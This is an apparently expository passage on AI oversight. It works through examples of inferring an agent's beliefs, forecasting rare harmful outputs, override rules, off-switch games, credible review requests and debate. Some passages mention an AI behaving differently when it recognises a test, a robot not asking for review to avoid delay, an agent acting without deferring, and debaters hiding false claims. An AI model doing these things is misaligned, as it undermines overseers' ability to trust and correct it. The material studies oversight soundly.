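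The error doesn't always shrink. If 60 children in 100 like chess, about 60% of players are good at mathematics even when nearly everyone plays. As long as the few who don't play are mostly children who dislike chess, parents still see a benefit of about 0.6, which is more than the cost. All 40 children who dislike chess keep playing, which loses 20 points per 100 children.

People with different blind spots can also sustain each other's errors. Spiegler describes firms considering a costly step that has no effect on profits. Half employ an analyst who looks only at finance, and the other half one who looks only at technology. Suppose a firm is profitable only when both factors are good, each factor is independently good half the time, and the step costs 0.6. If each firm takes the step whenever its own analyst's factor is good, the firms that take it really are more profitable. The finance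 analyst can't see that this is partly because some of them acted on good technology, and the technology analyst can't see that others acted on good finances. The firms waste an average of 0.3 each, and neither analyst can ever detect the mistake from the data the firms produce.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, ask when an agent's experience will correct its causal beliefs. In one of the two stories they contrast, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras to collect it, many escape, and the governor learns from the growing number of snakes that his model was wrong. In the other, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so nothing contradicts the belief.

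An overseer should therefore ask what evidence the agent's choices will produce. The van that blames the lamp expects water on 10% of mornings but will meet it on 30%, so it could discover its error. If it wrongly believed that the fast road flooded every day, it would avoid that road and never discover the error, like the short-sighted agent that never tried the unfamiliar road. This second error does less harm per day than some others, but the overseer can predict it much further ahead.

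### Recovering what the agent believes

An overseer who could learn the agent's causal model wouldn't have to consider every model that fits the record. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that this is possible for an agent that copes well with many changes. The result applies to decisions that don't affect the environment, as the van's choice of road doesn't affect the river. If an agent chooses optimally after every intervention in a large family, then in almost all cases the causal model of everything that affects its utility can be recovered from its choices. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by a small amount, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

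The overseer can infer the agent's beliefs by finding the point at which it switches choices. Suppose the overseer knows the agent's utilities and tells it that somebody will deliberately flood the fast road on a share $q$ of mornings, chosen at random. If the agent believes that the road floods naturally with probability $p$, its estimate of the chance of a flood becomes $q + (1-q)p$, and it should switch to the slow road when this reaches 20%. An agent that switches when $q$ reaches 10% must believe that $p$ is about 11%. If the overseer knows that the true figure is 30%, they can predict that the agent will mistakenly take the fast road when nobody floods it deliberately. To infer the agent's goals instead, the overseer has to assume its beliefs.

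*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the example of a thermostat to explain why an agent needs a model of its surroundings to cope with change. A thermostat keeps the temperature steady only while the machinery around it stays the same. An agent that could still do this while people rewired the machinery would have to keep track of what each part does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that keep the same environment but pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps. If the agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, an observer can work out from its choices the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

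$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer gives the agent goals that can each be met in either of two ways and notes which one it pursues. For example, the van could be given the goal of having either at most $k$ floods in its next 100 fast trips or more than $k$. If its choice switches when $k$ is around 30, it is acting as though the road floods on about 30% of trips.

If an event has a 30% chance and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the formula limits the error to 22 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 7 points for goals of 101 steps. If the event has a chance of one in a thousand, the error for goals of 101 steps can still be almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the chance itself. A capable agent may therefore know very little about rare disasters. An agent that pursues only immediate goals, even perfectly, reveals nothing about these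 probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's main condition. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The procedure in the main theorem recovers how the world works, but an overseer looking for mistakes wants to know where the agent is wrong about it. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure returns the agent's beliefs if the overseer assumes that the agent does well according to those beliefs, rather than in reality. The overseer can then compare them with what it knows about the river.

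*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, a case the original proof did not cover. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent performs well on some reachable goals and badly on others, an observer could construct a model that explains all the agent's behaviour but is wrong about the world. The overseer should therefore trust the recovered model only for the parts of the environment where the agent is nearly optimal.

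### What a clean record allows

An overseer can also forecast failures without modeling what the agent believes. Suppose the van has made 300 fast trips without a serious accident. If each trip has the same independent chance $p$ of an accident, the chance of 300 trips without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the overseer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower.

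The same calculation works for any number of trials. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. After a thousand trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

How long a clean record must be depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose the road is always dry and an accident has a utility of −1,000. The fast road is then better than the slow one only if accidents happen on fewer than about 0.6% of trips. It would take around 500 clean trips to show that, so 300 aren't enough.

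The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which would make its record less representative of its later behaviour.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting failures ignores how close the clean trials came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses a thousand times may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

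The method ranks the test requests by this probability and asks how quickly the highest values rise as the number of requests grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test and then extend the line.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10^6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 1.8 for the most dangerous request in 100,000. That request would produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful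 answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a hundred, but with an error that large, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. An overseer deciding whether to release a model should worry most about forecasts that are too low. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

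The forecasts depend on the test requests coming from the same source as the requests the model receives in use. They are also based on only ten values, so they can change depending on which requests happen to be in the test. The method requires the model's internal probabilities, or enough repeated attempts to estimate them, so an overseer who sees only a few finished answers can't use it.

### How people generalise from a few answers

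Most people decide what to use an AI system for by asking it a few questions and guessing what else it can do, without a causal model or a thousand tests. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

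For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model called BERT could learn. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

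These habits work badly for systems whose abilities don't follow the human pattern. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked out who was playing where in a football match after the players swapped positions, but failed on a nearly identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but misjudged which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

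A better model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user gives the first model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user concludes that the second model can do any mathematics and gives it equal numbers of questions on all three subjects, so it gets a third of them wrong.

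They then scored eight language models by how well people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, matched the models' real performance. When wrong answers mattered no more than right ones, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. When wrong answers mattered so much that people should use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, at 0.392. That gap is small, and all eight models are now old. People may also have since learned what to expect, as the researchers anticipated. Still, the result suggests that an impressive answer is a poor reason to trust a system with tasks where mistakes matter a lot.

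The same unevenness appears in newer models. In *CivWorldBench*, GLM-5.3 forecast quantities better than any other model in the comparison but scored below chance at inferring traits. Someone who had seen only its forecasts would have greatly overestimated its ability to infer traits.

Statistical methods may generalise more reliably than people do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probabilities, then uses them to predict held-out decisions, including some in new subject areas. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. An overseer who relies on a cheap, weak model should therefore be especially cautious about assuming that its answers about a risk will match its decisions.

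## When a predicted mistake justifies stepping in

An overseer who expects an agent to choose badly still has to decide whether to overrule it. Suppose the van's software now needs the office's approval for its choice of road each morning. Its gauge works perfectly with probability $r$. When the gauge fails, the software proposes the fast road whatever the river's level. Failures are independent of floods, and the office can't tell when they happen.

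The office would choose the slow road on its own, because a 30% chance of flood makes the fast road worth 1 and the slow road is worth 4. But a proposal to take the fast road is itself evidence about the river, so blocking every such proposal would often be a mistake.

### The override rule

The overseer should step in when it expects its alternative to beat the agent's proposal by more than the cost of intervening, with both values calculated after taking the proposal as evidence. For a proposal $a$, an alternative $b$ and a cost $c$, the condition is

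$$EU(b \mid a \text{ proposed})-EU(a \mid a \text{ proposed})>c$$

When the software proposes the fast road, the office can work out the chance of a flood in three steps:

1. With a working gauge, the software proposes the fast road only on the 70% of mornings when it is dry. With a broken gauge, it proposes it every morning. Fast-road proposals therefore come on a share 0.7$r$ + (1 − $r$) of all mornings, which is 1 − 0.3$r$.
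2. The software proposes a flooded road only when the gauge is broken and the river is high, which happens on a share 0.3(1 − $r$) of mornings.
3. Dividing the second share by the first gives the chance of a flood once the software has proposed the fast road:

$$\frac{0.3(1-r)}{1-0.3r}$$

The slow road is better only if the chance of a flood is above 20%, which requires $r$ to be below about 0.42. If the gauge works half the time, the chance of a flood is 17.6% and the fast road is worth 4.71. The office should then let the proposal stand, although it would have chosen the slow road on its own.

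Averaging over all mornings gives the same threshold. The software averages 8.2 with a working gauge and 1 with a broken one, so at $r$ = 0.5 it averages 4.6, while an office that blocks every fast trip averages 4. The two averages are equal when $r$ is about 0.42.

The threshold is lower when intervening itself loses points. If blocking a proposal delays the van enough to lose 1 point, the office should step in only when $r$ is below about 0.29. If the delay loses more than 3 points, the office should never step in, even if the gauge is always broken.

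In other cases the proposal also changes the overseer's estimate of the alternative. If the software receives reports of closed bridges before the office does, its proposal to take the fast road is evidence that the slow road is blocked.

A record of past trips can replace much of this calculation. The van met a flood on 25% of its fast trips, and that figure covers only mornings when the software chose the fast road. The office can therefore use it directly in the rule and step in if intervening loses less than 1.5 points.

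### When the fault lasts

The 42% threshold treats each morning separately. If a broken gauge stays broken, earlier mornings are evidence too. Suppose the office starts with $r$ at 0.5 and sees ten fast-road proposals in a row, but never hears how the trips went. A working gauge would produce such a run about 3% of the time, and a broken gauge always would. The office should lower $r$ to about 3% and block the eleventh proposal.

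But if it learns that all ten trips were dry, it should leave $r$ at 0.5. The software proposes the fast road on every dry morning whether or not the gauge works, so a dry trip is no evidence either way. A single flooded trip would prove that the gauge was broken.

### Ignoring the proposal as evidence

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a person who decides whether to approve an AI's action using only her own information, without considering why the AI proposed it. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason in roughly this way. The people who copied a stranger's bet on one box among 80 made the opposite error by reading too much into the stranger's choice.

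An overseer of the first kind can do worse with more information. Suppose another river floods after 30% of rainy nights and never after dry ones, and half of all nights are rainy. The van has a perfect gauge but needs the office's approval. An office that knows only the overall 15% chance of a flood values the fast road at 5.5, so it approves every fast trip the van requests, and the van averages 9.1. If the office also receives rainfall reports, it values the fast road at only 1 after rain and blocks it. The van's average then falls to 7, because the office lets an accurate rainfall report outweigh a gauge reading it can't see.

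Garber and colleagues prove that giving a poorly informed overseer more information can worsen the outcome, even when the AI is free to act without approval.

### What a check is worth

The office could also pay someone to test the gauge before answering a fast-road proposal. If the gauge works, the road must be dry, and the van takes it and earns 10 points. If the gauge is broken, the chance of a flood is 30%, and the office sends the van down the slow road, which earns 4 points. The value of the check is how much it improves on the best the office could do without it.

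| Chance that the gauge works | Chance of a flood, given a fast-road proposal | Value of the fast road | Best answer without a check | Value of testing the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.8% | 1.65 | Block | 0.43 |
| 25% | 24.3% | 2.70 | Block | 1.14 |
| 42% | 20.0% | 4.00 | Either | 2.00 |
| 50% | 17.6% | 4.71 | Approve | 1.76 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 8.77 | Approve | 0.41 |

The check is most useful when the office is undecided between approving and blocking. If the gauge nearly always works or hardly ever works, the check would seldom change the office's decision.

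A check has no value if its result can't change the decision, as with the earlier gauge that was right only 60% of the time. At $r$ = 0.5, if a test that is right 55% of the time showed a fault, the chance of a flood would be about 19%, and the office would still approve.

Looking at the river is better than testing the gauge, because a broken gauge doesn't mean the road is flooded. At $r$ = 0.5, an office that could see the road would gain 4.24 points per fast-road proposal instead of 1.76. If a camera reduces the score by 2 points a morning and a gauge test reduces it by 1, the camera is the better choice.

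### A robot that doesn't ask

In the road example, the office can step in whenever it likes. Overseers of fast or numerous agents often can't check every action, so they depend on the agent to ask for a review. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically. In its model, the AI knows how good its proposal is, the human knows what she wants, and she can intervene only if the AI asks.

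Tong's main example is a warehouse robot supervised by an operator with no background in robotics. The robot plans a fast, long-reach grab at an item on a top shelf. Its sensors can tell whether the shelf bracket is sound, and the operator can't see this from the floor. The possible results have these probabilities and values to her:

| Result | Value to the operator | Probability if the bracket is sound | Probability if it has partly collapsed |
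|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 70% |
| The robot drops the item | −700 | 0 | 20% |
| A normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| A faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0 |
| A pick 30% faster, with no incident | +500 | 80% | 0 |

The grab is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad bracket, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Halting the robot is worth 0, so she would halt it only if she thought the chance of a bad bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

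Suppose the robot detects a bad bracket and could ask for a review, which would lose 100 in time. If the operator treats the request as routine, she will still value the grab at +49 and let it go ahead. The robot can foresee this, so it avoids the delay by not asking, and the stack probably comes down. Both sides want the same result and calculate correctly from their beliefs, yet they lose 840 on average in a case where the robot knew of the danger.

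### How a credible request prevents the harm

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. When the robot asks, the operator knows that the grab is worth −840 and halts it, so her earlier estimate of 30% no longer matters. If the robot doesn't ask, she can infer that the bracket is sound and the grab is worth +430.

The robot still has to consider whether this operator would object. Tong supposes that some operators would accept the grab even with a bad bracket, and that the robot considers the two kinds of operator equally likely. Asking loses 100 points for certain but saves 840 if the operator would object, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an objection is above 100/840, or about 12%. At a 50% chance, the arrangement gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per proposal.

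A request is credible because of the rule behind it, and the operator has to know that rule. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce and therefore informative. If the robot asked before every grab, the operator would learn nothing from a request. She would be back at +49 and let everything through, losing 100 each time.

The operator can tolerate some false alarms. Suppose the robot knows that its operator objects, and it also asks before some safe grabs. She is right to halt after every request as long as the robot asks before fewer than 84% of safe grabs. But each false alarm loses her the 100 and a grab worth 430. If the robot asks before more than 60% of safe grabs, she would be better off if it never asked.

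The operator could instead have a person inspect the bracket before each grab. If the robot's requests carry no information, a perfectly accurate inspection is worth up to 252 points, since it raises the average from 49 to 301. With credible requests, the robot provides the same information for an average of 30 points per proposal, because it asks only 30% of the time.

The most important assumption in Tong's model is that the robot and the operator share a single payoff. A robot rewarded for each item it moves would have little reason to send a warning that stops its work. An overseer therefore can't make warnings credible just by announcing a rule. It also needs evidence that the agent follows the rule, such as a record of inspectors checking a sample of the grabs the robot made without asking.

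### Learning from repeated requests

An operator who at first ignores what requests mean may learn from results. A robot with a bad bracket topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, while a robot with a sound bracket never does either. She can therefore learn what the robot knew from the first accident, but only after the damage is done. If good and bad proposals can lead to the same visible results, she needs more trials. Making each result twice as informative roughly halves the number she needs.

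The robot could also ask in the first round, even though she will let the grab go ahead. If she understands the request afterwards, she will halt similar proposals from the next round on. The robot loses 100 now but makes later requests effective. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, this is better than never asking if the chance of an operator who objects is above about 13%, compared with 12% in the single-round case. Tong doesn't work out the best mixture of asking and waiting for her to learn from results.

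### When the agent decides whether to defer

In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the agent can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person switch it off. The agent wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. If the person judges correctly, deferring to her is never worse for the agent than acting alone. It is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

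*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell in which a software assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

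The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth supposes that the answer the assistant receives is sometimes wrong, because Alice misspeaks or deceives herself, or because the assistant mishears her. In this example, if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong, the assistant does better by booking without asking. In the first example, it would keep asking until about 31% were wrong.

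It may be reasonable for a well-informed assistant to overrule an unreliable answer, which is the override rule with the roles reversed. But as Neth points out, the game was supposed to keep people safe even if designers failed to specify the right goal. If the assistant's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth adds that the assistant might not value learning, for example if it has imprecise beliefs or expects to make errors when it revises them.

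In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a person first tells the agent some of her preferences. If her choices contain random errors and the agent is already certain what she wants, it never gains by deferring, because she can only introduce errors. The agent must be uncertain about her preferences to defer to such a person, but uncertainty may not be enough. If communication reduces utility, an agent that is certain won't defer even to someone who never errs, because it would lose utility to hear what it already knows.

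The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent does. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that an agent may rightly act without approval even when the person is perfectly rational and wants the same things. In their example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

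| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user approves only on version 2.0, and they average 1. They average 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, because the user then knows from a request that the code is modern. If either could tell the other everything, they would average 2.

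Garber and colleagues prove more generally that whichever side knows everything the other knows can make all the decisions, which agrees with the earlier proof about better-informed agents. When each side knows something the other doesn't, simple remedies can backfire. In a variant of the file example, a user who learns the exact version of her system gets a better result, but the AI asks her about only one of the two types of code instead of both.

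### Giving the overseer what the agent knows

An overseer that knew what the agent knew wouldn't have to guess the reasons behind a proposal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea central to Google DeepMind's plan for supervising highly capable AI. Its principle of *informed oversight* is that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always judged those outputs correctly. Misalignment here means that the AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend.

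Knowledge here includes any factor that researchers could read from the AI's internal activity, even if the AI can't put it into words. An AI that rejects loan applicants partly because of their ethnicity "knows" this reason in this sense, even if it would give a different one when asked.

Complete informed oversight is very ambitious, so Shah and colleagues first aim to judge one output at a time. One method is *debate*, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides which is right. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that one copy claims are faulty.

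Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, and Shah and colleagues report that researchers haven't established this. An AI can split a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can find the false part. The experiments they review, on models that are now old, gave mixed results. In one series, a judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Skilled human debaters helped the judge, but GPT-4 debaters didn't. Training language models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. People given a persuasive explanation may also defer to the AI.

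The benefit of informed oversight to the van's office depends on how the gauge fails. If the gauge goes blank and the software then proposes the fast road by default, an office that sees the same screen will know that the proposal isn't based on a reading. It gains as much as it would from testing the gauge, which is 1.76 points per fast-road proposal when $r$ is 0.5. But if the gauge sticks on "dry", the office sees the same false reading as the software and gains nothing. To detect that failure, someone has to test the gauge or look at the river.

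Shah and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it outside their plan. They give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. They call such cases "mistakes", although the AI may have had no way to know. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most severe accidents caused by people. The measures they suggest include more capable AI, separate systems that check whether an action is safe, gradual release, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme.

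Sometimes the overseer knows a fact the agent is missing. If an office knows that the dam upstream is about to flood the road, it should block the fast trip even when the gauge works perfectly, unless stepping in would lose more than 24 points or the office can tell the software about the flood instead.
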